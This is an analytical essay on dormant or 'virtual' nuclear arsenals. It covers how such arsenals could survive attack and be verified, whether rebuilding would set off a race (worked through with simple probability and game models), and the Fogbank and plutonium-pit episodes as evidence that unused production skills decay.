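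The United States could expand from its large stock, but Russia has the advantage in production. Albertson described Russia's warhead and missile production lines as "hot", meaning already running, and judged American infrastructure to be in much poorer shape. Satellites can photograph a factory but cannot count the warheads inside a bunker, and with the treaty gone the two governments no longer have to exchange data about their forces. Albertson expected estimates on both sides to become less certain as a result.

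The American example supports Gold and Wagner's plan, and to some degree RAND's, because both leave weapons in service. A country that bombed American warhead bunkers today would face retaliation from submarines already at sea, so the deployed force protects the reserve. Under Mazarr's plan, or that of Drell and Jeanloz, there would be no ready force to protect the parts and plants, which would have to survive an attack on their own.

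### Every step must survive

To disarm a missile on a submarine at sea, an enemy has to find and destroy the submarine or the missile, and both are very hard. Ford compares this with a dormant version of the same weapon, a warhead in pieces in one place, a missile in storage in another, and a submarine tied up in port. Before anyone can launch it:

1. technicians must reassemble the warhead;
2. crews must return the missile to working order;
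3. they must fit the warhead to the missile;
4. they must load the missile into the submarine;
5. the port must stay open;
6. the submarine must reach its patrol area;
7. the transport, communications and command links that join these steps must keep working.

An enemy who breaks any one of the seven steps disables the weapon. If each step has a 90% chance of surviving an attack, and the chances are independent, the chance that all seven survive is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The weapon is therefore slightly more likely to fail than to work.

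Duplicating sites greatly improves the odds that all seven steps survive an attack. If every step has two independent sites, an attack stops a step only by destroying both, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Each step then survives with probability 0.99, and all seven survive with probability 0.99⁷, or about 93%. The state needs to duplicate every step to reach that figure. If it has a second site for six of the steps but only one port, the probability falls to about 85%.

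The weak assumption is that the sites would fail independently. Two assembly halls may share a power line, a road or a small group of specialists, so one attack could stop both, and an enemy will look for such shared points. It can also aim all its weapons at the step that is easiest to break, rather than spreading them evenly over the seven steps as the calculation assumes. Wilson warned that a virtual arsenal would present only a few targets.

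Wilson and the Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov both feared that a conventional attack could paralyse rebuilding before it produced anything. Schelling added the risk of sabotage, especially where only a few routes connect the warheads with their missiles. The danger from conventional weapons is a problem for RAND's plan, which counted on superior American conventional forces to stop a violator. Precise conventional weapons that can destroy a violator's new factory can also destroy the dormant factories of Russia or China. Both governments would have reason to demand limits on such weapons before they gave up their ready missiles.

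Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command systems, wrote in Mazarr's book that some part of a virtual arsenal must survive and remain able to rebuild even if inspectors miss a breakout and nobody gets a warning. During the Cold War the superpowers spent heavily on command systems that could survive a large attack and still order a reply, and by Blair's account they mostly failed. They had to protect only finished weapons and the links to them, while states with virtual arsenals would also have to protect the factories.

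### What an attacker learns from inspection

Secrecy would be the cheapest way to protect a virtual arsenal, but an agreement cannot allow much of it. Inspectors would have to confirm that each state has taken its weapons apart, that the parts remain where the state says they are, and that nobody has begun to reassemble them. They would need to know where every store and plant is, what it holds, and how work there normally proceeds, which is nearly the same information an attacker needs. Mazarr conceded in 1997 that verification and survivability "trade off fairly directly", and he was not sure that the conflict had a solution.

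Ford observes that better inspection makes the conflict worse. States would trust a system only if it found everything important, but a complete list of what it found would also be a list of targets. A poor system would protect the sites but leave states unsure whether the others had disarmed. Intelligence agencies would be searching as well as inspectors. Schelling expected that in a disarmed world, the agencies would give their highest priority to learning exactly where rivals' rebuilding plants were and how ready they were.

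The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many more sites a state would need if inspection revealed their locations. Suppose an attacker with good maps can destroy any given site half the time, up from one time in ten without them. With two sites per step, each step now has a 75% chance of surviving, and the whole chain has a chance of 0.75⁷, about 13%. To get back above 93%, the state needs seven sites per step, which gives the inspectors 49 sites to visit instead of 14. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar rise.

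Practice drills make it even harder to tell a dormant arsenal from an active one. A state would have little reason to trust a rebuilding plan it had never rehearsed, so its crews would sometimes have to move parts, open assembly halls and perhaps load dummy warheads. From outside, such a drill looks like the first day of rebuilding. Inspectors could tell the difference only by watching the work up close, and they would then also learn which building the process depends on.

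### Going underground

If Drell and Jeanloz are right about deep tunnels, an attacker gains little from knowing a site's location, so inspectors can visit freely. Burial is the only one of the usual solutions that removes the cause of the conflict between inspection and protection.

Burial works best for things that can stay in place, such as stored plutonium or a machine shop. Ford objects that a set of safe caverns is not a working arsenal. Parts have to move from one tunnel to another and then to a missile or an aircraft, which has to leave from the surface. An attacker who cannot crush the cavern can still block its entrance or destroy the road. Of the seven steps in the submarine example, burial clearly protects the first three. The port and the voyage out are as exposed as before, and if two such steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing both is 81%.

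Deep tunnels would also protect a state that cheated, by letting it keep building weapons in buried plants while other states looked for a way to stop it. Ford notes that only hastily rebuilt earth-penetrating nuclear weapons might reach such plants. That would give states a reason to design their dormant arsenals around those weapons, which are harder to make than simple bombs.

### Adding sites

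A state could instead build so many sites that no attacker could hit them all. This could work in principle, but most countries could not afford it. Ford sees a possible benefit in the expense, because virtual arsenals would spread less widely if only a few rich states could afford credible ones. That would do little to reassure a small state with a powerful neighbour, which would be asked to give up ready weapons, or the hope of them, for a dormant force that its neighbour could destroy.

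Spare sites protect an honest state, but they also add places where parts can go missing and give a dishonest state more room to hide them. A state that wanted to rebuild quickly would keep finished components in stock, and Ford points out that such stocks would make cheating much easier because a government could store them almost anywhere. If each of 49 sites legally holds warhead parts, finding parts there is not evidence of cheating. Inspectors have to know how many there should be and whether any have been removed.

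### Inspection that hides detail

Warhead verification poses a related problem. Governments closely guard warhead designs, and an inspector who measures a warhead's radiation precisely could work out much of its design. British and Norwegian scientists therefore jointly built a device called an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a warhead in a closed container, an electronic unit compares the measurement with what the state has declared, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. Both sides must trust the electronics, since the owner might have rigged them or the inspector might have hidden a recorder inside.

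Physicists at Princeton University have tested a method of verifying warheads that needs no secret electronics. Their test used blocks of metal in place of a warhead. They shine neutrons through an object onto a set of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to another. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads the first detector with a count of 700 and the second with 300. If the object is genuine, both finish at 1,000, so the image is blank. If the owner has substituted something else, the totals differ. The owner loads two sets of detectors this way, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use with the object being tested and which with a warhead known to be real. This deters the owner from loading false counts. If the two objects match, the inspector learns this without learning how either is made.

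Both methods would be valuable for Mazarr's plan, in which warheads continue to exist and inspectors must confirm that the object in a bunker is one of them. Garry George, an analyst at Sandia, has suggested going further and designing new warheads that are easy to verify. All of this protects the secret of how a warhead works, but even a perfect information barrier would not conceal the bunker's location, which an attacker would need to know to destroy a dormant arsenal.

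Hiding locations requires a different method. Navies already rely on a version of it, since other states can know how many missile submarines a country has without knowing where they are at sea. A treaty could try something similar on land. For example, a state could keep its warhead parts in 40 identical sealed containers, move them among many storage sites, and give inspectors a numbered list of the containers without addresses. At each inspection, the inspectors would choose four numbers at random, and the state would have to reveal where those containers are and let them be checked. The state could then move everything again, so a leaked report would give an attacker only four outdated locations.

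This can be a fairly strong check. If the state had secretly emptied five of the 40 containers, a single inspection would miss the fraud about 57% of the time, but six inspections would all miss it only about 4% of the time. The method has two serious limits. It protects Mazarr's stored parts much better than the production capacity on which RAND relied, because nobody can move an enrichment plant or a plutonium workshop every month. It also cannot find a warhead that was never declared.

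The second limit is the harder one. In *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, a talk published by New Paradigms Forum, Ford said he feared that colleagues who had written on verification were underplaying cheating that a present nuclear power plans in advance. Such a state would have years to set material aside before the treaty and the first inspection, so inspectors would check later declarations against a false starting figure. No method of inspecting declared sites solves this problem, however well it protects the sites' secrets.

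Inspectors would therefore have to look well beyond the declared arsenals. Perkovich and Acton concluded that, to make rearmament detectable, every state with reactors, enrichment or reprocessing plants, uranium reserves, "or even transshipment ports" would have to accept more intrusive controls. In 2008 they observed that none of the nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty employed anyone full time to work out how to verify the elimination of its own arsenal.

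Political conditions have since become less favorable. New START required much less than a treaty on virtual arsenals would. It covered deployed weapons but not stored warheads, while a virtual arsenal agreement would require each government to show the other the sites on which its survival depended. Albertson doubted that even New START's modest inspections could continue without the treaty, because Russian secrecy laws would prevent Moscow from sharing classified data unless a binding treaty required it, and the United States would not willingly host Russian inspectors on its bases without one.

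Leaving a few finished weapons in service, as RAND proposed, would ease the conflict more reliably than tunnels or shuffled containers. A small number of missiles on hidden submarines could deter an attack on the dormant plants, so inspectors could know exactly where the plants were without putting them at much greater risk. However, the world would still have nuclear weapons, and only a handful of states would be permitted to own them, the same inequality that made RAND's participants doubt the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

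## Whether rebuilding would turn into a race

Keeping a few finished weapons in service would also make a crisis more stable, because a rival could not disarm their owner simply by rebuilding faster. Eliminating the last weapons would remove that assurance. Suppose two former nuclear powers can each rebuild within a month, and a war between them looks likely. Each may start rebuilding only because it expects the other to and fears being second. Critics of complete disarmament have warned of this kind of crisis, a reconstitution race, since 1960.

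### What the critics expect to happen

Herman Kahn described how such a race might end in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In his scenario, a disarmament agreement breaks down and one side has a clear lead, either because it cheated earlier or because it is better at rearming. In a passage Ford quotes, Kahn wrote that this side might "feel compelled to perform a great public service" by halting the arms race before a balance of terror returned. The most reliable way to halt it would be to destroy the other side. Kahn was being sardonic, but the leader's reasoning holds together, because a nuclear war would be one-sided only for a short time.

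In a 1984 book, Kahn called a race to rebuild a "mobilization war". He thought the better organised side might win it without firing a weapon, because a dominant position would let it block its opponent's diplomatic and military moves. He also assumed that governments would hide some weapons or components beforehand as insurance. He considered a disarmed world "hopelessly unstable" unless someone found a reliable answer to these hidden stocks.

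Schelling discussed the subject in a 1962 article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", and returned to it in 2009. In the later work he wrote that when war breaks out or looks likely, every responsible government must consider that other responsible governments will mobilise their nuclear plants, so all of them will hurry to get deliverable weapons. The first government to finish could immediately use its weapons on the enemy's plants, go on building, and demand surrender. It could instead threaten to use them unless the enemy let inspectors or saboteurs hunt down its experts and fissile material. Or it could attack the enemy's leadership and demand surrender from whoever remained.

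Schelling remarked that all of this would be in the interest of self-defence. No government in his account breaks the treaty for gain, so catching cheats would not prevent the race. He recalled that near the end of the Second World War some Americans feared a German bomb. He noted that people still speculate about whether, if Germany had not already surrendered, the United States should have used one of its bombs on Berlin and demanded that Germany admit teams to find and destroy its nuclear establishment. He concluded that in a disarmed world "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, any war could become a nuclear war".

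In 1997 Kenneth Waltz, who doubted that weapons factories could deter anyone, wrote that forces able to retaliate after an attack had removed "the temptation to move first" and that virtual arsenals would bring it back.

The political scientist Charles Glaser argued in 1990 that disarmament could reduce American security by making conventional war more likely, according to Rendall's *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (2007). Glaser's later essay, "The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited", appeared in 2008 in May's *Rebuilding the NPT Consensus*, and Schelling listed it among the few works that openly questioned the goal of total disarmament. Critics use "the instability of small numbers" to describe a scenario in which a conventional war breaks out in a disarmed world, the former nuclear powers race to rebuild, and the better prepared government uses its weapons first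 and wins.

A race could also begin with an election campaign. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, take up a question Schelling raised about political parties that campaign for rearmament. Disarmed states that banned such campaigns would restrict political rights, but if they allowed them, rival governments' analysts, who are used to assuming the worst, would have to decide how to react before anyone had voted.

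### The comparison with 1914

Critics often illustrate the danger with the outbreak of the First World War. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and the Schlieffen Plan assumed Russia would mobilise slowly enough for German forces to win their main early objectives before the larger Russian army was ready. Once Russia began to mobilise, each day Germany waited left it less time to carry out the plan. In Ford's summary of the critics' argument, one power's decision to mobilise therefore amounted to a decision for total war.

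A state that can rebuild in 30 days while its rival needs 60 has an advantage that will expire, as Germany did in 1914. The temptation to use it is in one respect greater, because the first state to rebuild nuclear weapons faces a rival with none, whereas the great powers of 1914 all had armies that could fight back.

But rebuilding leaves more room to stop. The German plan ran straight from mobilisation into an attack through neighbouring countries. Reassembling warheads at home for a month requires no invasion, and the government can halt the work on any day. It is also disputed whether leaders lost control in 1914. As Rendall notes, the historian Marc Trachtenberg has criticised the view that the war gives grounds for fearing an accidental nuclear one. The comparison is better evidence that a deadline can tempt a government to act than that a timetable can force it to.

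### How long the leader would be ahead

The size of the temptation depends partly on how long the leader's advantage window lasts. A simple formula gives its length:

window = detection delay + follower's rebuilding time − leader's rebuilding time

The detection delay runs from the day the leader starts work to the day the follower starts, so it includes any time the follower's government spends arguing about the evidence. The figures below are invented.

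| Leader needs | Follower needs | Detection delay | Advantage window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 30 days | 60 days | 10 days | 40 days |
| 30 days | 20 days | 10 days | none |
| 300 days | 300 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 300 days | 600 days | 10 days | 310 days |

Suppose one state starts rebuilding ten days before its rival. If both need 30 days to build a first weapon, the leader has one on day 30 and the follower has one on day 40. If the follower needs 60 days, it finishes on day 70. If the leader makes another weapon every two days after its first, it has five before an equally fast rival finishes one, and twenty before the slower rival does. Five weapons might not destroy a rival's scattered plants, but twenty could do far more damage.

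The table partly answers Schelling's question of whether the world would be safer if rebuilding nuclear weapons took longer. Lengthening everyone's rebuilding time equally leaves the window at 10 days. But if one state takes twice as long as the other, longer rebuilding times make the window much larger. A treaty that dismantled more of each state's plants could therefore increase the leader's advantage, unless it also kept the states about equally fast. But a project that takes 300 days also gives inspectors more time to find it, and diplomats more time to stop it, before anyone has a weapon.

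### When staying dormant is the better choice

A government in a crisis also has to guess what its rival will do. In the following game, two states each choose whether to stay dormant or rebuild, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs, again invented, show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

| | Rival stays dormant | Rival rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| State stays dormant | 10 | 0 |
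| State rebuilds | 8 | 4 |

The best outcome for two states is for both to keep their arsenals dormant. Rebuilding alone is slightly worse for a state, because it gives a temporary lead but destroys the treaty. If both rebuild, they return to an armed standoff. The worst outcome for a state is to stay dormant while the other rebuilds.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival rebuilds. Staying dormant yields 10(1 − *p*) on average, while rebuilding yields 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, which is 8 − 4*p*. Dormancy is better only if *p* is below 1/3. If *p* is 20%, dormancy yields 8 and rebuilding yields 7.2, but if *p* is 40%, they yield 6 and 6.4.

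Two states can end up racing to rebuild even if both prefer mutual dormancy to any other outcome. If State A thinks there is a 40% chance that State B will rebuild, A rebuilds. State B reasons the same way, so if it learns that A is nervous, it has to raise its own estimate of the chance that A will rebuild. This is the mechanism behind Schelling's argument that each "responsible" government has to assume the others will rebuild. If one state rehearsed its rebuilding plans during a tense month, that could be enough to push the other's estimate past the point at which it would rebuild.

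The limit rises if a state caught dormant can still rebuild safely because its plants would survive an attack. Suppose that raises its payoff in that case from 0 to 3. Dormancy then has a payoff of 10 − 7*p* and is the better choice until *p* reaches 2/3, so protecting the plants doubles the suspicion the arrangement can withstand.

If the payoff from rebuilding alone is more than 10, dormancy fails. With a payoff of 12, for example, a state does better by rebuilding even if it is certain that its rival will stay dormant, so no reassurance from the rival can help. Safe plants don't help either, because the state isn't acting out of fear.

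Schelling's emphasis on war matters because a state that is losing a conventional war may not value the treaty above a temporary lead, even if it would in peacetime. "Would a government lose a war without resorting to nuclear weapons?" he asked. His own essay contains some evidence that it might. He counted about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons, and nobody used them, even though the United States failed to win in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan. But neither country's survival was at stake in those wars, so they are weak evidence about a war between two great powers in which the loser expects conquest.

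### Replies to the race argument

Michael Mazarr, whose design would let states rebuild within days or weeks, did not think a race would be unstable. He considered it "highly unlikely" that governments would adopt doctrines for launching weapons as soon as crews had reassembled them. Ford saw no basis for this confidence. He argued that the faster state would have a strong reason to strike, whatever its doctrine, unless the slower state's plants were entirely safe from attack. He added that, unlike Mazarr, supporters of taking missiles off alert usually expect states with a reason to launch on warning to do so regardless of official policy. Mazarr may be right about what most governments intend in peacetime, but they could easily change their doctrines during a war.

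Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, expected forces to return to readiness gradually. He argued that once some were back on alert, they would steady the next phase of the crisis, provided that the inactive weapons were also safe from attack. He noted that the Soviet Union had raised the alert level of its strategic forces in many Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing. Ford was astonished that Blair conceded that weapons on alert have a steadying effect, and asked why they should then be dismantled in the first place.

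Ford's objection is fair against plans that end with no weapons at all, but it does not apply to RAND's plan, which keeps a few in service throughout. Blair's argument starts too late, with a crisis in which both sides already have some weapons on alert. Kahn and Schelling feared the weeks before that, when only one side does.

Schelling suggested, without much confidence, that rivals might avoid a race by negotiating a crash "rearmament agreement", under which all sides would build small deterrent forces while the inspectors already in place for disarmament watched. In the game, this would raise the payoff from mutual rebuilding. If that payoff rises from 4 to 6, however, the limit on *p* falls from 1/3 to 1/4, because a government that expects a less harmful outcome when both sides rebuild is more willing to start rebuilding. The agreement would do more good if inspectors could hold the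 faster state back until the slower one caught up, since neither would then face a rearmed rival while its own arsenal was still dormant.

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009), who worked on a disarmament project at the Stimson Center, argued that Schelling had exaggerated the power of a handful of nuclear weapons. He cited Ward Wilson's argument that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the fighting ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded. Bollfrass reasoned that the great powers would have to accept this view before they agreed to disarm, and that they would also have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. A government would then gain less by rebuilding and would be less frightened if its rival did.

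A credible conventional response would make dormancy more attractive in the game. If it lowered the payoff for rebuilding alone from 8 to 5, dormancy would be the better choice until *p* reached 5/9. But while RAND's analysts could imagine outsiders using conventional forces to stop a state like North Korea, they found it very hard to imagine the same against China or Russia. Perkovich and colleagues observe that the most powerful states do not let others enforce unwelcome readings of international law on them, citing the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iraq.

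The point about cities also leaves out much of Schelling's account, in which the first state to rebuild aims at laboratories, plants and leaders. A dormant arsenal has far fewer vital sites than a country has cities or army units, so even a small nuclear force could badly damage it.

Bollfrass's best argument is political. He wrote that the United States and Russia would not have disarmed unless their relationship was already stable. The relationship probably would be stable when the last warhead was dismantled, but it could worsen over the following decades while the plants remained in place.

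It therefore makes more sense to ask under what conditions a race would occur than whether it would. In *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2016) looked for conditions that would give states little incentive to rearm out of fear that an adversary might. He also pointed out that virtual abolition relies on the same logic of self-help that people normally use to explain why disarmament is impossible. In 2009, Schelling was unsure who was studying the conditions that would discourage rearmament, and referred readers to essays by Scott Sagan and Sverre Lodgaard in the same issue of *Dædalus*.

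By the reasoning so far, a race is unlikely if each state's plants would survive an attack, the states can rebuild at similar speeds, and a state that rebuilt alone would face a severe penalty. Plants that can survive an attack do the most to reassure a frightened government. Only the penalty will deter a government that wants weapons for their own sake.

### The contest in speed

Governments that fear a race to rebuild will prepare to win it, even in peacetime. Waltz expected countries with virtual arsenals to "worry incessantly" about falling behind in the ability to produce weapons quickly. Mazarr thought differences in how fast countries could rebuild were perhaps the most serious obstacle to his plan.

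Suppose two states each need 30 days to rebuild a first weapon and would each detect the other's work after 10, so whichever starts first gains a 10-day window. State A then spends money to cut its time to 20 days, purely to protect itself. If B now starts first, it gains no window, but if A starts first, its window is 20 days. B cannot tell why A made the improvement, so it cuts its own time to 20 days as well. Both windows are back at 10 days, but the states have spent a lot of money, and in the next crisis they'll have 20 days instead of 30 to talk before the first weapon is ready.

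The competition would favour different weapons from those of the Cold War, ones that could be built quickly. Kahn gave the example of the American M-60 tank, whose best turret was a single casting that only a few foundries could make. A turret in several pieces was slightly worse, but almost any foundry could cast the parts, so a country that expected to mobilise should prefer it. A state planning to rebuild nuclear weapons would likewise have reason to choose warheads that technicians could assemble quickly. Mazarr suggested modular warheads with fissile material that is easy to remove. Kahn also recommended doing research in advance and preparing orders that would start the whole process at once.

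States would start a rebuilding race from unequal positions. In a 2010 paper that Ford cites, James Acton, Edward Ifft and John McLaughlin noted that Russia continually remanufactures its warheads, while the United States built its own once and has since monitored and maintained them. Russia can therefore probably make far more plutonium pits a year, a difference they called "strategically problematic" in such a race. Political systems may also differ in speed. Mazarr worried that legislatures and pressure groups would slow a democracy in a crisis. Some American weapons experts told Ford they doubted their country could legally resume underground nuclear tests under present environmental rules, although a president might waive these in an emergency.

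A treaty could try to make every state equally slow to rebuild. Some analysts have proposed controls on cruise missiles and on space rockets that could double as long-range missiles, since a state that had them would start with an advantage. Ford doubts that equal speeds are possible. Negotiators would have to compare secret warhead designs, military procedures, and conventional forces that could attack a rival's plants. They would also have to keep rebuilding speeds equal as technology changed. Kahn noted that a single experiment may be enough to give one side a lead.

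States that lacked the means to compete might improvise, and Ford fears their hurried designs would be unsafe. Blair expected command systems left idle for years to be more prone to error when crews suddenly had to fit warheads to missiles again. The state furthest behind in a race may therefore be the most dangerous to its own population.

### Many states at once

Schelling imagined rebuilding plans in the United States, Russia, Israel, China and "half a dozen or a dozen other countries". Brad Roberts, an American nuclear policy analyst, thought that if the former nuclear powers made rebuilding part of their defence plans, others would do the same, and each country's precautions would give its neighbours a reason to take more. He called this danger "wildfire" proliferation. In 1997 he counted 22 countries that possessed or controlled separated plutonium.

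Small suspicions of several rivals can together make rebuilding the better choice. Suppose a state has several rivals, each with a 10% chance of rebuilding in a given crisis, and considers being caught unprepared by any one of them as bad as in the two-state game. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* rivals rebuilds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With three rivals that is about 27%, below the limit of 1/3. With four it is about 34%, so a fourth rival makes rebuilding the better choice. If the state's plants are safe and the limit is 2/3, rebuilding becomes the better choice only with eleven or more rivals.

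In practice, states would watch one another, so if one began rebuilding, widespread rebuilding would become more likely. Ford expects that the United States, China or Russia might not respond to a rival that had built only a handful of weapons, but that a small country such as Israel would have to. A minor violation could therefore lead the most exposed states to rebuild, even if the great powers thought it tolerable.

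Limiting dormant arsenals to a few great powers would reduce the number of deliberate programmes, but any country with a large civil nuclear industry would still have some ability to join a race. Ford concludes that the risk may arise whether or not anyone adopts virtual arsenals. If so, he suggests, deliberately keeping the capacity to rebuild could be the least bad choice for former nuclear powers.

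### What missile defences would do to the window

Schell and Payne hoped that missile defences would blunt a violator's first weapons. Ford, speaking for the Bush administration in 2007, added that even defences that a violator could eventually penetrate would give other states more time to respond. Payne noted that missile defences could also protect the dormant plants.

Missile defences can shorten or lengthen the window in which only the leader has a usable force, depending on which side has them. Suppose two states each need 30 days to build a first weapon and two days for each one after that, and the follower starts 10 days late because it takes that long to detect the leader's rebuilding. Suppose also that a defensive system can reliably stop four missiles, so an attacker needs five. If only the follower has such a system, the leader has no usable force until day 38 and the follower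 has its first weapon on day 40, so the window shrinks from 10 days to 2. If only the leader has one, the follower has no usable force until its fifth weapon is ready on day 48, and the window grows to 18 days. If both have one, the window is still 10 days.

No real system is so exact, and a leader might not want to risk a city on it. But the example shows why small rebuilt forces are so sensitive to defences that would hardly matter against thousands of warheads. Payne admitted that unequal defences could make an abolition agreement much harder to reach. Unequal defences would also encourage states to keep larger dormant plants, to build enough weapons to overwhelm the other side's interceptors.

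Nuclear-armed states already develop weapons to counter defences their rivals have not yet built. According to Perkovich and colleagues, Russia is developing five new delivery systems that could bypass future American defences, including hypersonic missiles and a nuclear-powered torpedo. If nuclear-armed states dismantled their warheads but continued such projects, each would still have to consider how quickly the others could get through its defences.

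### The comparison with deployed arsenals

After describing these dangers, Ford argues that dormant arsenals should be compared with the real alternatives, most obviously today's deployed weapons, rather than with a world of deep peace. Critics say deployed weapons are also unstable and needlessly costly, and that they tempt leaders into hasty use. Nothing guarantees that the present balance will last.

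Deployed weapons also bring some risk of nuclear war every year. Waltz wrote that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero", but Rendall replied that even a very small risk makes war nearly certain over a long enough time unless the risk keeps falling. Rendall thought 1% a year was a reasonable guess for the Cold War. At that rate, the chance of at least one war passes 50% after 69 years.

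The damage a war would do matters as well as its probability. Perkovich and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack with 18 relatively low-yield weapons, mainly on military targets in Northeast Asia, could kill 2.1 million people within weeks. Nine countries together now have more than 12,000 nuclear weapons. A war that began with a race to rebuild could be a catastrophe on the scale of that attack, but it would probably do far less damage than the present arsenals could, unless the two sides kept rebuilding while they fought.

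Small ready forces are another alternative, and some of the people who worry most about deployed arsenals prefer them to zero. Rendall thinks Russia and the United States would ideally give up all their nuclear weapons, but he doubts they could bind themselves not to rearm during a conflict. He also fears that a failed attempt at disarmament would make catastrophic war more likely, so he recommends deep cuts to about 200 warheads each. Perkovich and colleagues also judge that, in current political conditions, negotiated restraints on existing arsenals offer a better balance of benefit and risk than abolition.

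No one has data with which to estimate the yearly risk from dormant arsenals, but hypothetical numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a crisis serious enough to start a race happened once every 20 years, half of such crises led to one, and a quarter of the races ended in nuclear use. The yearly risk of nuclear use would be 5% × 50% × 25%, or about 0.6%. The risk from deployed weapons is also uncertain. Rendall wrote that there was no way to tell whether the chance of nuclear war over the previous half-century had been 40% or only 15%. Spread evenly over fifty years, those figures come to about 1% and 0.3% a year. The hypothetical risk from dormant arsenals is lower than the first figure but about twice the second.

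## Whether a dormant capability stays usable

A government that plans to rebuild its weapons within 30 days assumes that its technicians can do what their predecessors did decades earlier. Machines wear out, suppliers close and experts retire. Workers in a factory in regular use notice such losses quickly because something stops working, but a state with a dormant arsenal may not notice them until it tries to rebuild in a crisis.

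### Skills that nobody can write down

Schell's case for weaponless deterrence assumed that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) disputed this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They distinguished explicit knowledge, such as the physics in textbooks, from tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words, equations or diagrams. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is tacit, since most people who can do it could not explain how.

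Tacit knowledge passes from person to person through practice, so it disappears if the people who have it die without training successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". A state that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work, not just copy it.

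Part of their evidence, which they summarised in the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, comes from the first bomb programmes. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet designers tried to copy it with Stalin's full backing and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the first bomb.

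During those four years the Soviet Union also had to create a plutonium industry in the ruins of a war, so they do not show how long the design alone would have taken. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because a state with a dormant arsenal would already have its plutonium.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews at the American weapons laboratories bear more directly on the problem of a dormant arsenal. Designers there used computer programs of up to a million lines but insisted that the work still required human judgement. The United States then had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast. In a song from the Livermore laboratory, quoted by Gusterson (2005), a designer warns his colleagues that "you'll never find designers like me", no matter whom they mentor.

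### The material that nobody could make

The United States has since had to relearn two processes. One produces a material code-named Fogbank, used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Its composition is secret, though journalists have guessed that it is a very light solid that fills the space between the two explosive stages of a hydrogen bomb. The plants that made it in the 1980s stopped in the 1990s and were then dismantled, except for a small pilot plant.

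In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American nuclear weapons plants, began a programme to refurbish the W76. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, NNSA by then no longer knew how to make Fogbank, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left.

NNSA knew this, so it planned to open a new plant by March 2005 and spend two years perfecting the process there, while staff experimented in the pilot plant and looked for a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA moved money from the pilot plant to other projects. It dropped the substitute early, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them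 in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

The production problems cost NNSA $69 million. It spent $22 million solving them, $23 million developing a substitute after all, and $24 million keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, on standby during the delay, which included keeping its technicians in practice. The $24 million is one of the few published figures for the cost of keeping part of a nuclear weapons complex ready without using it.

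GAO blamed bad management more than lost knowledge. The new plant and the warhead were each a year late. But even the original schedule allowed about seven years from the start of the programme to the first warhead, while RAND's plan for virtual abolition depended on rebuilding hundreds of weapons within months.

The engineers who finally made working Fogbank did not at first know what had fixed the problem. Later research, which Ford describes, found that the old process had accidentally introduced an impurity the material needed. The modern process had made Fogbank too pure to work, so technicians now add a little of the impurity on purpose.

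This loss differs from the kind MacKenzie and Spinardi described. The workers of the 1980s could not have taught their successors about the impurity, because they apparently never knew it mattered. Only continued production with the same ingredients would have preserved the process. After years of work, engineers understand the process better than their predecessors did and can record the impurity's role. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA called the new Fogbank "as good as, if not better than, the original product".

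NNSA had run into similar trouble before Fogbank, when it refurbished the W87 warhead. That project ran about two years late and cost over $300 million more than planned, partly because NNSA was restarting a production system that had run down. In its own review of the project, NNSA warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". After the Fogbank failure, GAO recommended that NNSA adopt realistic schedules for such programmes, but it later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

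### Eighteen years to replace a pit

The other process makes plutonium pits. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made them until 1989, when the government closed it because of plutonium contamination. The closure interrupted production for the W88, another submarine warhead. With the Cold War ending, nobody at first saw much need for more pits. After the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, planners realised they would have to monitor the W88 by taking pits out of the stockpile and examining them, and would need new pits to replace those.

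Los Alamos set up a small production line and delivered its first pit in 2003, but NNSA did not approve a pit for the stockpile until 2007, eighteen years after Rocky Flats closed. The laboratory had to meet modern safety and environmental rules, so it developed new methods of machining, welding and inspection. It also cast its pits, while Rocky Flats had worked the metal into shape. Cast metal is slightly weaker, and the design had so little room for error that even this small change in performance mattered. The laboratory had to show, without a nuclear test, that the new pits would work.

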